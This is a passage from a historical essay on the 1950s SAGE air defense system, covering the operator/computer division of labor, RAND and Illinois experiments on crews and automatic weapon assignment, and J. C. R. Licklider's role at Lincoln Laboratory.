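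Each operator saw only part of this. Some displays were always on a given operator's screen, and the operator could switch on others or ask the program to prepare one specially. The program could also force a very high-priority display onto the screen without a request. Levenson's track monitor at Cape Cod had depended on warnings of this kind, and in SAGE they were a general feature of the consoles. Filtering made the picture readable, but it also made operators depend on the program's categories. An aircraft in the wrong category might not appear on the screen of the person who needed to see it.

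Operators sent much less information to the computer than it sent to them. They entered data with pushbuttons and switches, and each console could hold between 25 and 100 bits of input at a time. Together the consoles could hold a little over 4,000 bits, which the computer read every several seconds. If it read them every five seconds, the whole crew could send about 800 bits a second. By comparison, the computer could generate more than 100,000 bits a second for their screens. The lower rate did not restrict operators much, because even 25 bits can distinguish more than 33 million messages, which is ample for choosing an action and naming the track it applies to.

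Operators acted on a track much as they had at Cape Cod, by setting a switch and using the light gun. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* lists assigning identification numbers as one use of the gun. Odle's *Serving on a SAGE Combat Crew* (2022), an account of later service at the center in Duluth, Minnesota, describes how a controller and a technician paired a fighter with its target. The controller called out the fighter's call sign, the type of attack, the altitude and the speed, and the technician pressed the corresponding buttons and said "Set". The controller then aimed the light gun at the target and pulled the trigger, and the computer began calculating the interception.

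If the program rejected an action, the small screen could show the reason. An operator who had made a mistake could then correct it instead of waiting for a result that would not come.

### The division by function

The table combines accounts by Everett and colleagues, IBM, Hemphill and Air Training Command with a Lincoln Laboratory memorandum on tracking, *Automatic Tracking System Transfer Function* (1957).

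| Function | What the program and equipment did alone | What they proposed or reported | What people decided | What people could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar input | Sent returns to the center and put them on one map | Showed all returns to the mapper | Which echoes were clutter | Masked unwanted returns |
| Tracks | Started, confirmed and updated tracks | Passed difficult tracks to monitors | Whether doubtful returns were an aircraft | Started tracks and took over difficult ones |
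| Height | Sent a request to the radar site and pointed the antenna | Nothing further | When the antenna was on target | Adjusted its aim |
| Identification | Compared tracks with flight plans | Reported departures from a flight plan and gave details on request | Whether an aircraft was known or unknown | Set the label on the track |
| Weapon assignment | Kept count of the weapons available | Gave places and times at which each squadron could intercept | Whether to send fighters, and from where | Chose among the squadrons shown |
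| Interceptor guidance | Calculated headings and sent them by data link | Displayed headings for an operator to read out | Tactics, and when to send fighters home | Changed the tactics or the assignment, or gave orders by voice |
| Handover | Sent tracks to the neighboring center | Warned the neighboring center of aircraft on the way | How to settle problems between sectors | Coordinated directly with the neighboring crew |

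In radar input, a person's decision could control the program without that person sending it a command. SAGE kept the photocell masks tested at Cape Cod. According to IBM, each echo from the smaller, gap-filling radars appeared on the mapper's screen as a blue flash followed by a lasting yellow glow, and a filter let the photocell detect only the flash. The mapper hid clutter from the photocell by painting over it with a liquid that blocked blue light, but could still see the yellow glow and judge whether the area needed to stay covered.

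A similar device seems to have controlled where the program could start tracks. Hemphill describes an automatic initiation area discriminator, a photocell mounted over another screen, and the December 1955 *Biweekly Report* lists mapping equipment for both area discriminators and radar mappers. People therefore probably covered parts of this screen too, to mark where an operator rather than the program would start tracks. If so, the split between manual and automatic zones in the March 1953 demonstration had become a standard control.

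In the automatic areas, the program started a track from two radar returns that passed a distance test, much as at Cape Cod. By 1957 it treated the track as tentative until it matched further radar data, so two chance echoes from clutter were not enough to establish one. The program then maintained the established track on its own or, if it had difficulty, left it for a person to monitor.

Air Training Command told its students that SAGE made air surveillance more complicated, "even though the human error factor is virtually eliminated". The claim about human error is harder to believe than the one about complexity. SAGE removed the mistakes that people made in reading out and plotting positions, but it introduced tasks in which they could make new ones. A mapper could cover the wrong echo, and a track monitor could overlook an error that the program had not detected.

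In principle, operators had broad power to override the program. According to a manual by the SAGE Programming Agency (1970), the Air Force unit that maintained the programs, operations staff chose whether functions ran automatically or semi-automatically by using switches to modify the program's automatic features. The manual dates from more than a decade after the first center opened, so it is weaker evidence for which switches existed in 1958. In practice, operators could send only those commands for which the designers had provided a switch and a routine.

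Handover to the next sector was the most automatic function. When an aircraft left a sector, the computer sent its track to the neighboring center over a telephone line so that tracking and interception could continue. IBM called this crosstelling. Surveillance officers in the two sectors dealt directly with problems that their subordinates could not resolve. A separate headquarters, the combat center, supervised several sectors and could shift weapons among them. Its computer received summaries from the direction centers but no raw radar data.

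### One unidentified aircraft

Hemphill follows a single aircraft through the system as it worked in early 1959, and the other accounts add some of the steps. Suppose the aircraft has no flight plan on file and is approaching the coast at 480 knots.

A long-range radar detects an aircraft, equipment at the site sends the return to the direction center as a digital message, and the program establishes a track as more returns arrive. Up to this point, nobody has had to read out a position or mark a board. If the program has trouble following the aircraft, a track monitor in the air surveillance room can help.

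The computer immediately sends the site a request for the aircraft's height, which also turns the height-finding antenna toward the aircraft. An operator at the site makes the fine adjustments, checks that the antenna is on target and presses a button to send the reading back. SAGE automated the messages that had gone by telephone in Cape Cod but kept the operator who aimed the antenna.

Meanwhile the program labels the track "Pending", and it appears on the screens in the identification room. Flight plans have come in by teletype, and manual data technicians have put them on punched cards for the computer to read. The identification officer can point to the track and to a flight plan that might match it, and the computer shows the height, speed and heading of each within seconds. If there is no match within a minute, during which the aircraft flies eight miles, the officer must set the switches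 for "Unknown" and point the light gun at the track.

The track now passes to the weapons room, where the senior director assigns it to a weapons director. The weapons director asks for a display showing which squadrons have aircraft ready, and where and when each could make the interception.

An example with made-up numbers shows what such a display could add. The aircraft is 200 nautical miles out and flying straight toward the coast, so it covers 8 miles a minute. Squadron A is directly ahead of it on the coast and needs five minutes to get its fighters into the air. Squadron B is 60 miles along the coast and needs two. The fighters fly at 600 knots, or 10 miles a minute, and the climb is left out. If t is the time in minutes until they meet:

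- for squadron A, 200 − 8t = 10(t − 5), which gives t = 13.9 minutes, 89 miles from the coast
- for squadron B, 60² + (200 − 8t)² = (10(t − 2))², which gives t = 13.2 minutes, 94 miles from the coast

The more distant squadron would arrive about 40 seconds sooner. Few people could see that from a map, and the computer could repeat the calculation for every squadron as the target moved. But the weapons director had to consider more than the times when deciding whether to hold squadron B back for a second group of bombers. The director ordered one squadron to scramble and assigned the interception to an intercept director.

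A light and a sound alert the intercept director to the assignment. When the fighters are airborne, the weapons director enters this by switch, and the computer begins calculating their course. Once they appear on the display, the weapons director chooses the tactics, and the computer takes that choice into account. The headings go directly to the fighters by data link, or the intercept director reads them to the pilots over the radio. In either case, the intercept director follows the interception on the screen and can ask the computer for details.

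The pilot, not the ground crew, controlled the final attack. Odle explains that in later practice a pilot whose own radar had found the target said "Judy" and took over the interception. A pilot who had not done so by a range of six miles had to break away and attack again from behind. After the interception, the intercept director changed the fighters' assignment to "Return to Base", and the computer worked out their course home.

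In the manual system, people had to relay information at almost every step from the radar to the pilot. In SAGE, most operators acted when an aircraft's status changed from pending to unknown, from unknown to assigned, or from assigned to under attack. Between those changes, the data usually moved automatically.

### Why the designers kept people

Everett and colleagues wrote that many tasks "are better performed by the man", and gave three reasons. Operators could pass the computer's results by telephone or radio to places without an automatic connection. They could recognize some patterns faster and more meaningfully than the computers of the day. Most important, they made tactical judgments, such as identifying aircraft and committing weapons. Pattern recognition and judgment were both on the human side of the Fitts list, but relaying messages, which depended least on human talent, was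 not.

People relayed messages by voice telephone where automatic transmission was, as Everett and colleagues put it, "either unnecessary, too expensive, or not feasible". Punching flight plans onto cards was the same kind of work. These jobs would disappear when someone installed a better connection, and reading headings to pilots was already being automated. Les Earnest, who worked on guiding interceptors at Lincoln, recalled in the talk with Wong and Edwards that commands went by voice radio at first and that the data link then automated them. Different contractors built the link's transmitter and receiver, and one had to redesign its equipment because nobody had specified which end of each number to send first.

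Mappers, track monitors and height operators had their jobs because the program could not yet do them well enough. It could not reliably distinguish an aircraft from a hillside, follow every track through clutter or make the final adjustment to a height-finding antenna. These tasks involved decisions, but hardly tactical ones. Whether an echo was an aircraft had a correct answer, which a better program or radar could in principle have found. Everett and colleagues limited their claim about patterns to "our present computers", so they did not rule out computers doing this work later.

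No measurement could determine how many fighters a weapons director should commit and how many to hold in reserve. The case for leaving this decision to a person rested on judgment rather than on the limits of 1957 equipment. The paper argues only that officers would choose better than a program, and does not separate this from the claim that an officer ought to be responsible for the choice. The chain of command assigned responsibility, with the weapons and identification branches answering to a senior director, who answered to the sector commander.

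Identification, which the paper also counts as a tactical judgment, fits the description less well because a rule settled much of the judgment in advance. IBM notes that aircraft with a working Mark X transponder, a radio device that answers a coded signal, were identified automatically. The program compared the others with their flight plans. If an aircraft was still unmatched after a minute, the rule required the officer to choose "Unknown". The officer had real discretion only during that minute, in judging whether a late or off-course aircraft was the one in a flight plan.

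Preventing an unauthorized missile launch was another reason to keep people, though Everett and colleagues do not mention it. Earnest later led the team that obtained safety certification for the nuclear warhead of the Bomarc, an unmanned interceptor missile that flew under SAGE control. The team had to prove that equipment failures were extremely unlikely to launch a missile by accident, and that no one person could launch one, or in Earnest's words that it would take "at least two berserk people". The second requirement made one person a safeguard against another, whether or not people were better than computers at recognizing patterns or weighing tactics.

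## Experiments with crews and with automatic control, 1952 to 1960

Everett and colleagues argued for keeping people in SAGE but offered no measurements of people and programs doing the same job. Two laboratories outside MIT collected some of the missing evidence. RAND's Systems Research Laboratory in Santa Monica, California, put whole crews into a copy of a manual direction center, gave them steadily heavier traffic, and observed how they coped. The Control Systems Laboratory at the University of Illinois built an air defense system in which a computer could choose targets, assign fighters, and steer them, and ran it both with and without human help.

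### RAND's four crews

In August 1950 John Kennedy, a consultant to RAND, pointed out the need to study human factors in systems that combine people and machines. *The Story of SDD*, an internal history (Marzocco, 1956), dates the resulting laboratory to May 1951. Its early staff were the psychologists Kennedy, W. C. Biel and Robert Chapman and the mathematician Allen Newell. They chose to study air defense partly because RAND's electronics division was already working on it. They built a fairly complete copy of the direction center at Tacoma, Washington, one of the manual stations that controlled interceptors, and partial copies of three early warning stations.

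The laboratory ran four experiments there, each with its own crew and code name.

| Run | Dates | Crew | Purpose or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casey | February 4 to June 8, 1952 | 28 college students | To study how a complex organization behaves |
| Cowboy | January and February 1953 | Air Force | Added a neighboring direction center and the division's control center |
| Cobra | February 1954, about five weeks | Air Force | To introduce RAND's enlarged staff to the work |
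| Cogwheel | From June 17, 1954, two weeks | Air Force | To teach officers of one air division the method |

In *Simulation in RAND's System Research Laboratory*, Chapman (1957) wrote that each of the four runs involved about forty men for six weeks. Those round numbers fit the middle two runs better than the first or the last.

Analysts predicting a system's performance usually applied a "degradation factor", a deduction for its operators' failings. The RAND group suspected that operators could also raise performance if they cared about the system's goal and knew how well they were meeting it. The gap between actual and desired results would then act like the error signal in an automatic control system, and the crew would keep changing its methods to close the gap. To allow this, the experimenters gave the crew as much freedom of action as a real crew had.

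IBM machines calculated the simulated flights in advance and printed the data for the mock radar screens. The crew also received flight plans and early warning reports. *Cogwheel* (Chapman and Weiner, 1955) summarizes a half-hour film of the last crew at work, in which tellers, plotters and interceptor directors do the jobs of the manual system. After each period of operation, the crew met to discuss it, using the experimenters' reports of what had gone wrong, and then worked out its own changes in procedure.

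In Cowboy the crew worked eight hours a day for about five weeks while the experimenters periodically made the problems harder. By the end, according to Marzocco, the crew could handle problems that it could not have managed without the training, as the students had done the year before. Chapman said the load a crew could handle increased "several fold", but he gave no numbers of aircraft. The crews had learned to separate important information from unimportant and to take shortcuts in processing it.

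A made-up example shows how such a change could multiply a crew's capacity without anyone working faster. Suppose a teller can call out ten positions a minute and reports every aircraft once a minute. The teller can then handle ten aircraft. Suppose the crew then agrees to report identified friendly aircraft only every five minutes, and nine aircraft in ten are friendly. If N is the number of aircraft, the teller must make 0.1N reports a minute for the unknown ones and 0.9N/5 for the rest, a total of 0.28N. Ten reports a minute now cover about 35 aircraft. The drawback is that an aircraft labeled friendly and flying at 300 knots travels 25 nautical miles between reports, so labeling one wrongly could do more harm.

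RAND's own *Air Defense Study* called for realistic exercises, and the experiments support that recommendation. They also mean that any estimate of how much a computer added to air defense depends on which manual crew is used for comparison. A computer that tripled the capacity of an unpracticed crew might increase a practiced crew's capacity by much less.

The experiments are much weaker evidence on how to share work with a computer, because the IBM machines only supplied the problem and the crews solved it without them. A SAGE crew could not have copied the plotters' shortcuts, because the program did the plotting and ran its routines on a fixed cycle. SAGE operators could change their own habits, but they could change the program's behavior only where the designers had given them a switch. The experiments with the Tacoma copy could not show whether a crew would adapt as well with half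 of its procedures written into a program.

Chapman attributed the learning to practice under realistic conditions combined with knowledge of results. That is plausible, but all four crews had both, so the experiments cannot separate their effects. The simulation also depended on the people running it. When an interceptor reached a bomber, the staff worked out the result of the fight by hand. *Simulating Systems Expertise*, a historical paper on the RAND work, describes the psychologists as struggling to keep their distance from a crew and equipment that needed their constant intervention. The simulated raids did not react to the defense. Chapman accepted this because the crew's actions had little effect on where the aircraft flew. That is truer of a single raid than of a series, in which an enemy can learn from one raid how to fly the next.

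In *The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments* (1959), the laboratory's founders, Chapman, Kennedy, Newell and Biel, compared a crew to an organism adapting to its surroundings. They argued more generally that complex systems can reach the performance people want only if designers and managers leave them room to change how they operate. The four crews did change how they operated, and they improved. However, the experiments could not show that this freedom was necessary, because all of RAND's crews had it and none were held to fixed procedures for comparison.

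### The System Training Program

The Air Force was more interested in the training than in the theory. RAND's staff briefed Air Defense Command on Casey in August 1952, and the command agreed to supply the crew for Cowboy. Fourteen of its headquarters officers, including the vice-commander, Major General F. H. Smith, came to watch. In May 1953 a joint study group recommended a System Training Program with the same features as the experiments: a realistic simulated attack, training for the whole team at once, and immediate reports of the results to every member.

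Moving this from one laboratory to working radar stations was largely an engineering job. RAND collected data on the characteristics of the radars in the 27th Air Division, which included southern California, and on the terrain that blocked their view, the local air traffic and the handling of flight plans. From this data it built a library of flights, noting where each radar would pick up or lose each aircraft. RAND's IBM 701 computer traced the chosen flights through a two-hour exercise, calculated every echo for every station and controlled a camera that recorded the echoes as spots on 70-millimeter film. At the station, a machine read the film and put the echoes on the crew's real radar screens. A second device added the fighters under the crew's control. Scripts supplied the telephone calls that a station would receive during an attack, and a reporting team followed the exercise.

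Air Force headquarters had insisted on a thorough test in one division before any large commitment, but planning for wider use began before the test. Air Defense Command asked RAND in January 1954 to plan for 150 sites and submitted a formal requirement for 152 in July. The first installation, at Boron, California, followed in August. In the first operational test, the equipment and the problem materials proved unsuitable without changes. Headquarters nevertheless approved the wider program on October 15, 1954, ten months before it proved suitable in a second test.

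Marzocco wrote that the training was clearly working even while the equipment was not, and cited the senior officers who watched it and recognized its importance. Their approval explains why the program grew. By May 1956 seven air divisions had it, and each received two new problems a month. But the officers' approval does not show whether crews at Boron defended California any better, and the laboratory results, though impressive, came from people who had spent weeks practicing full time.

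As part of the same program, RAND's training staff began discussing with Lincoln Laboratory in 1954 whether SAGE crews would need similar training and whether simulated raids could help check the new system. According to Marzocco, replacing manual air defense with SAGE would require more people, more skill from each of them, and closer teamwork. The need for training therefore seemed likely to grow, even though SAGE automated the plotting.

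In April 1955 General Smith telephoned RAND's head, Frank Collbohm, to ask for help with SAGE. RAND's managers and trustees felt that the work conflicted with the organization's main purpose, but accepted it because no other contractor was available. Lincoln Laboratory would write the master program and adapt it for the first few centers. RAND would adapt it for all the others, maintain it, and train the crews. In a January 1956 newsletter, RAND (1956) described both the programming and the training as jobs for its new System Development Division, which later became the System Development Corporation.

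By the autumn of 1956 the division was combining the requirements of manual and SAGE exercises in the programs that calculated flights and problems on the newer IBM 704. The laboratory therefore passed on to SAGE a method of training in which the whole crew faced a simulated raid and was then told how it went. The finding that crews could handle several times their initial load came from a manual center, and RAND had no SAGE crew with which to repeat it.

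### A computer that chose the weapons

The Illinois experiments, by contrast, started with a computer that did nearly everything. They grew from a 1953 proposal by A. T. Nordsieck for the air defense of ships. Nordsieck reasoned that once machines could start and follow tracks automatically, they would produce more accurate tracks than people could act on, and the choice of weapons would also need to be automated.

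The laboratory called its working model Cornfield. *Evaluation of the ICON I (JNS) Control Program* (Murray, 1957) describes how two radar sites sent their data to TASC, a special-purpose computer that tracked the aircraft. TASC displayed a clear picture on 19-inch screens and sent the same information to ILLIAC, the university's general-purpose computer. ILLIAC's memory held 1,024 words, an eighth of the core memory in SAGE's AN/FSQ-7, and the first control program, ICON I, nearly filled it.

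ICON I first gave each hostile or unidentified aircraft a threat score, a weighted sum of how long the system had tracked the aircraft, how near it was to a ship needing protection, and how fast it was closing on that ship. An operator could add to the score based on other information, such as the apparent size of the raid. When the score reached a set threshold, the program found the best available weapon of each type by distance, then used weights that people had set beforehand to choose among them. If it chose a fighter, it then calculated the steering instructions.

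ICON I chose the weapon instead of listing the options for an officer, which was closer to the weapons director's job than anything SAGE's program did alone.

The program still needed a good deal of help from people. Murray worked through an imaginary attack by a single bomber on an aircraft carrier, with fighters on patrol 80 miles out and a ring of missile ships 50 miles out. By the time the bomber had flown past two fighters to the edge of the missiles' range, people had performed at least six operations. They had to send the fighters to their patrol stations, identify them on the display, make voice contact, notice that an interception had failed, change the bomber's status so that the program would assign another weapon, and send the first fighter back. If someone also thought to launch a replacement as soon as the first fighter left its station, the second interception could take place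 100 miles from the carrier instead of 70.

Murray concluded that, against one intruder, ICON I could do no better than the best manual control. It could calculate quickly, and with timely support from operators it would carry out a planned defense reliably. Any intelligence in its actions came from the people who chose the weights and placed the weapons. The argument for automatic control therefore depended on large raids, in which the arithmetic and bookkeeping would overwhelm a crew.

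In a large raid, however, the program had a different weakness, which was that it did not change a fighter's assignment once made. Suppose a lone aircraft appears to the northeast and draws off a fighter, and then three bombers approach together from the northwest, all heading for the same missile ship. The ship can engage two targets at a time and has time for three shots at each, with a 65 percent chance of success per shot. A bomber that faces all three shots has about a 0.04 chance of surviving (0.35³), which Murray rounded up to 0.05. The ship cannot fire at the third bomber until it has dealt with one of the others, so the third bomber faces two shots at most, and Murray put its chance of survival at about 0.15.

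Adding the three chances gives an average of 0.25 bombers getting through, or one for every four such raids. If the program had called the fighter back and the fighter had shot down one of the three, the average would have fallen to 0.10. A controller watching the screen might well have seen this and changed the assignment. Murray proposed a better program that might have done the same.

Murray also explained why trials of such a system are hard to interpret. The result of a simulated battle depends on the weapons, chance and the people involved as well as the quality of the decisions. A fair test should strain the control of the defense without sending so many bombers that no controller, human or automatic, could stop them with the weapons available. The testers also need some idea of what good tactics would be, though anyone who knew those tactics in full detail could write them into the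 program.

### With human help and without it

In 1958, the laboratory compared different amounts of human intervention in an experiment called ARTFUL. Cornfield had to defend an area 20 miles wide against a simulated attack. In *Experiments on the Performance of an Automatic Air Defense System*, Sinaiko and Shpiner (1960) reported that performance was generally very good whether the system ran fully automatically or with some human intervention.

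Details in the same report weaken the apparent conclusion that the operators were unnecessary. ARTFUL's "heavy load" was a script of 22 targets, of which only ten would reach the protected area if nobody stopped them. Sinaiko and Shpiner used the same script as the light load in their own study. With no human help and three to six interceptors, Cornfield let through an average of fewer than one bomber in every two runs. Operators could hardly improve on that, so ARTFUL could not have shown much benefit from human intervention even if they had been very good at the job. They could have made things worse, and apparently they didn't, so ARTFUL is modest evidence that intervention did no harm in an easy battle.

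The number of runs is also a problem. ARTFUL and a further experiment, CAREFUL, used four runs under each condition, on the assumption that four would give stable results. Sinaiko and Shpiner tested this assumption by running the automatic system alone ten times against one script. They found no statistically significant differences between the first four runs and all ten, but some agreement was guaranteed because the ten included the four. They also warned against applying the result to runs with operators, whose performance would vary more because of learning, boredom, fatigue and motivation. With only four runs, an experiment could easily miss a real difference between a system with operators and one without them.

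Sinaiko and Shpiner's main study excluded human intervention in the battle. A newer program, ICON II, judged the threats, assigned and steered the interceptors, and could withdraw assignments. Sinaiko and Shpiner combined three loads, four numbers of interceptors and two ways of placing them, and ran each combination four times, for 96 runs of 30 minutes each. The table gives the share of targets killed with three of the four numbers of interceptors.

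| Targets in the attack | Targets aimed at the protected area | Killed by 3 interceptors | Killed by 4 | Killed by 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 10 | 68% | 77% | 91% |
| 29 | 13 | 62% | 77% | 87% |
| 37 | 17 | 57% | 69% | 85% |

Extra interceptors mattered most under the heaviest load. When the attack grew by two-thirds, the share of attackers killed fell by six percentage points with six interceptors and by eleven with three.

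However, the share of targets killed is a poor measure of how well the defense worked. With six interceptors, as many as 15 percent of the targets survived, but they were passing by, and no target reached the protected area at any of these loads. At the lightest load, the six interceptors shot down about 20 targets, at least ten of which would not have reached the protected area anyway.

In one of the two placements compared, all the interceptors waited on a circle 30 miles from the center, and the program could send any of them anywhere. In the other, one interceptor stayed overhead, and the program could use it only for kills within 20 miles. Keeping one overhead reduced the average number of targets killed from 23.3 to 21.6, but it also reduced the number that got through from 1.19 per run to 0.39. It helped most when the run started with only three or four interceptors.

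Keeping a reserve was one of the decisions that SAGE left to the judgment of its weapons directors. Here a program followed a fixed rule about reserves, and the rule prevented two-thirds of the bombings. This doesn't make the judgment unnecessary, because people wrote the rule before the battle and the experimenters could run the same attacks with and without it. An officer at a console had one attack to deal with and did not know how many more bombers were coming. But the result shows that at least part of the decision could be measured, and that some of an officer's skill could go into the program in advance.

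The small attack had left operators nothing to improve, but the result was very different when Sinaiko and Shpiner used the heavy script from CAREFUL, which sent 60 targets in three waves at the protected area. In an average run, six interceptors killed about 41 targets and let 19 through. Most leaks came in the third wave, whose targets all flew straight in and nearly ten of whose twenty got past. To stop everything, each interceptor would have had to make ten kills in half an hour, or one every three minutes. A fighter flying at 600 knots covers only 30 nautical miles in that time, so six interceptors may have been too few. If so, the script broke Murray's rule about not overwhelming the weapons, and the failure is little evidence of whether people would have directed the interceptors better.

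### How far Cornfield resembled SAGE

Every target in these scripts returned a strong signal, without background noise such as echoes from Mount Monadnock, rain or jamming. The computer therefore never had to decide whether an echo was an aircraft, the task that occupied SAGE's mappers and many of its track monitors. The RAND crews' experience doesn't provide evidence about this task either, since Chapman credited their improvement to better handling of information and not to better detection of faint echoes.

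The interceptions were also easier. ILLIAC counted a kill and erased the target whenever an interceptor came within five miles of it. In the Cape Cod flight tests, success at a mile and a half meant only that a pilot might have finished the attack from there. In the paper exercise, Murray's missiles missed about a third of the time. If Cornfield's interceptors had also missed some of the targets they reached, the program would have had to send them back for second attempts, and the heavier loads would have tied up its weapons for longer. But the simulated aircraft were subject to some human error in the early runs, when laboratory staff "flew" the interceptors on training devices, following ILLIAC's orders. Automatic interceptors replaced them for the last two-thirds of the series.

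The tests also left out identification. The program could shoot at any target that met its threat test, and in these scripts the only loss from shooting down a passing aircraft was the interceptor's time. Over North America, most passing aircraft were airliners and other friendly traffic. Cornfield's results therefore apply to the weapons director's job but not the identification officer's, and only to a battle in which every aircraft on the screen was already a legitimate target.

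## Licklider and the psychologists at Lincoln Laboratory, 1951 to 1957

Lincoln Laboratory had its own psychologists while RAND was running its crews in Santa Monica. The best known was J. C. R. Licklider. His recollections and the surviving records support a smaller part in SAGE than leading its human factors work, for which he often gets credit. They also suggest that he came to computers largely through his research on hearing and through experimental machines that Lincoln engineers built alongside SAGE.

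Licklider specialized in psychoacoustics, the study of how people perceive sound. During World War II he studied at Harvard how noisy and distorted a voice on an aircraft radio could become before listeners stopped understanding it. *Joseph Carl Robnett Licklider*, a memoir by his MIT colleague Fano (1998), describes Licklider's most surprising discovery, that speech remains largely intelligible when equipment preserves only the moments at which the sound wave crosses zero. In July 1950 he moved to MIT, where he held a post in electrical engineering and hoped to start a psychology department.

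### The one psychologist in Project Charles

Air defense soon took up much of Licklider's time. In Aspray and Norberg's *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (1988), he said of Project Charles, "They needed one psychologist and 20 physicists." He remembered the study as lasting two summers and the time in between, but it took only about half a year. *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett*, a biographical encyclopedia entry, also describes him as the only psychologist but dates the study to 1952, a year too late.

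Valley's committee had already proposed a central computer, so his presence doesn't show that he influenced the study's main recommendation. *Extending Interactivity* (2019), a popular history, says he pressed for human factors research during the study. That is plausible given what he did next, but the book offers no evidence for it.

When Lincoln Laboratory opened, Licklider and a young engineer, Herbert Weiss, created a group to work on presenting information. About half its members were experimental psychologists and half were electrical engineers. Licklider described the group's job as building display equipment and then making it work well for the person using it.

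Accounts differ on who led the group. According to the encyclopedia entry, the psychologist George Miller was its official leader and Licklider was a consultant who worked closely with him. A chronology drawn from Licklider's papers lists him as a consultant to the laboratory from 1952 to 1955 and as the group's unofficial leader. Fano calls Licklider the leader and Miller the co-leader. These accounts are compatible if the two men shared the work and Miller held the title.

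After a couple of years the laboratory moved from the MIT campus to the suburbs, and Licklider and Miller flipped a coin to decide who would go with it. Miller went and Licklider stayed. Licklider later said they both thought they had lost. The Cape Cod System remained in Cambridge with Whirlwind while SAGE developed at the new site in Lexington, so staying on campus did not by itself separate Licklider from the experiments. The computer designer Wesley Clark explained this division in Pelkey's *Interview of Wesley (Wes) Clark* (2010), recorded in 1988.

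Licklider toured ten or twelve universities to recruit for the group. He gave candidates the Miller Analogies Test, a reasoning test unconnected with George Miller, and his rule was to hire anyone who scored 85 or better. He did not much care what they already knew. He let the recruits spend up to half their time on their doctoral research but told them they would lose interest in it within six months, and by his account they all did. The recruits included William McGill, later president of Columbia University, Herbert Jenkins, Joseph Bennett, and William Harris, who was still at the laboratory in 1988.

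### Reading radar by eye and by ear

The group mainly studied how people find information in a radar picture. Most SAGE operators worked from tracks that the program had already processed, so research on the raw picture was more relevant to the mappers and height operators than to the weapons directors. It also applied to the manual stations, which were still defending the country when the group began.

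The psychologists worked with electrical engineers on data transmission and with engineers from the Polaroid Corporation on analog graphics. A remark in Licklider's interview suggests that some research at Lincoln was closer to SAGE's consoles. Describing his later plans for research on computers, he mentioned comparing another pointing device with a light pen, and said that Jenkins did that sort of thing at Lincoln. A light pen does much the same job as SAGE's light gun. If Jenkins ran such experiments in the early 1950s, they could have helped the console designers, but Licklider gave no date or results.

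Licklider developed auditory radar, which presents radar echoes as sound, with the electrical engineer William Huggins and a statistician from the Air Force's research center in Cambridge. The military flew them around to try it, and Licklider recalled that they could "literally count the blades in a jet engine".

The spinning blades make the strength of the echo rise and fall. For example, if the echo varies 3,000 times a second as individual blades pass, and a slower pattern repeats 100 times a second as the whole rotor turns, the engine has 3,000 ÷ 100 = 30 blades. Listeners could tell two aircraft apart unless both had the same type of engine, and could hear when an engine was going wrong.

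This could have helped with identification, a weak point of the manual system, especially at night. But the technique did not suit search radar well. A beam 1.5 degrees wide, from an antenna that turns once every 15 seconds, stays on an aircraft for only about a sixteenth of a second per turn. A listener would probably have needed a separate radar that stayed pointed at the target. SAGE also reduced each echo to a short digital message at the radar site, so the sound would have needed a separate channel to reach the direction center.

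Licklider gave no figures for how often listeners identified an aircraft correctly or at what range. He said others had tried the idea during the war and forgotten it, and that people forgot it again after his own group's work.

### Whether he led SAGE's human factors work

In January 2000 the science writer M. Mitchell Waldrop wrote in *Technology Review* that Licklider "headed SAGE's human-factors team". Deneen (2001) reposted the passage to an online forum in *Computing's Johnny Appleseed*. *Extending Interactivity* describes Licklider as co-director of radar-display development for Lincoln Laboratory. In an earlier popular history, Rheingold (1985), who had interviewed Licklider, described him more cautiously as a consultant at Lincoln and a human factors expert who took part in planning air defense communications.

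These descriptions have some basis. Licklider helped found a group that was supposed to make displays usable, in a laboratory whose main purpose was air defense. Fano makes a fuller case, pointing out that the new system needed people to direct the fighters, which gave experimental psychologists plenty to do, and that Whirlwind had screens and light guns. He concludes that Licklider's first close encounter with a powerful digital computer was with an interactive one.

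However, Fano infers this encounter from where Licklider worked and does not describe an occasion on which Licklider used Whirlwind. In 1988 Aspray and Norberg asked Licklider whether he had known the people in MIT's Servomechanisms Laboratory and the work on Whirlwind. He replied that he had spent a little time there and had read the book by the engineer Gordon Brown, whom he knew slightly and who was the only person there he really knew. His answer suggests that he did not direct the design of the displays for Whirlwind or its successor.

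The strongest evidence against the larger claim is that the psychologists as a group had almost no direct connection with the laboratory's digital computer work, according to historical research based on Lincoln's organization list of July 1953 and a 2001 interview with Miller. That work included SAGE's consoles, which depended on the program. With so little contact with the computer's designers, the psychologists could have supplied useful findings about human vision, but they could hardly have been in charge of how operators and the computer shared tasks.

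Fano, Rheingold and *Extending Interactivity* do not cite the kind of evidence that would support the stronger claim, such as a chart placing SAGE's operator research under Licklider, a memorandum from him about the consoles, or an experiment by his group that led the engineers to change a specification. The closest evidence is D. B. Yntema's November 1955 comments on the interceptor specification. If Yntema's Group 36 was the psychologists' group, those comments are evidence that it had some say in SAGE's design, but Licklider did not write them, and they date from the last year of his consulting.

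Licklider's later career may have added to the confusion. Fano notes that Licklider served for several years on the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board and chaired a special committee on human factors. So he did lead human factors work for the Air Force, but as an outside adviser and probably after he had left Lincoln.

### Models of hearing and the limits of analog computers

Much of Licklider's own research in these years was on hearing, and it gave him reasons to want a computer that had nothing to do with air defense. In 1951 he published a theory of how people perceive pitch. It proposed that the nervous system compares a sound with a delayed copy of itself, a calculation called autocorrelation:

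A(d) = the average over time of x(t) × x(t − d)

Here x(t) is the sound wave at time t and d is the delay. A wave that repeats every 10 milliseconds matches a copy of itself delayed by 10 milliseconds, so A is large at that delay, and the listener hears a pitch of 100 cycles per second. A sound made up only of tones at 300, 400 and 500 cycles per second also repeats every 10 milliseconds, so the theory can explain why listeners may hear a pitch of 100 cycles per second in it even though it contains no such tone. Licklider observed that nerves could delay, multiply and average signals, at least approximately.

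He built models from analog equipment to explore such theories. In *More on Licklider*, a collection of colleagues' recollections, the psychologist John Swets describes laboratories with six-foot racks of electronics on all four sides and room in the middle for a ping-pong table. Each operation in an analog model normally needs its own hardware. A model that tried 40 delays in each of 30 frequency bands, for example, would need 1,200 multipliers, and changing the theory would mean rewiring them. A digital computer can reuse one multiplier and needs only a new program when the theory changes. Licklider concluded that he could not model the brain as he wanted with analog machines.

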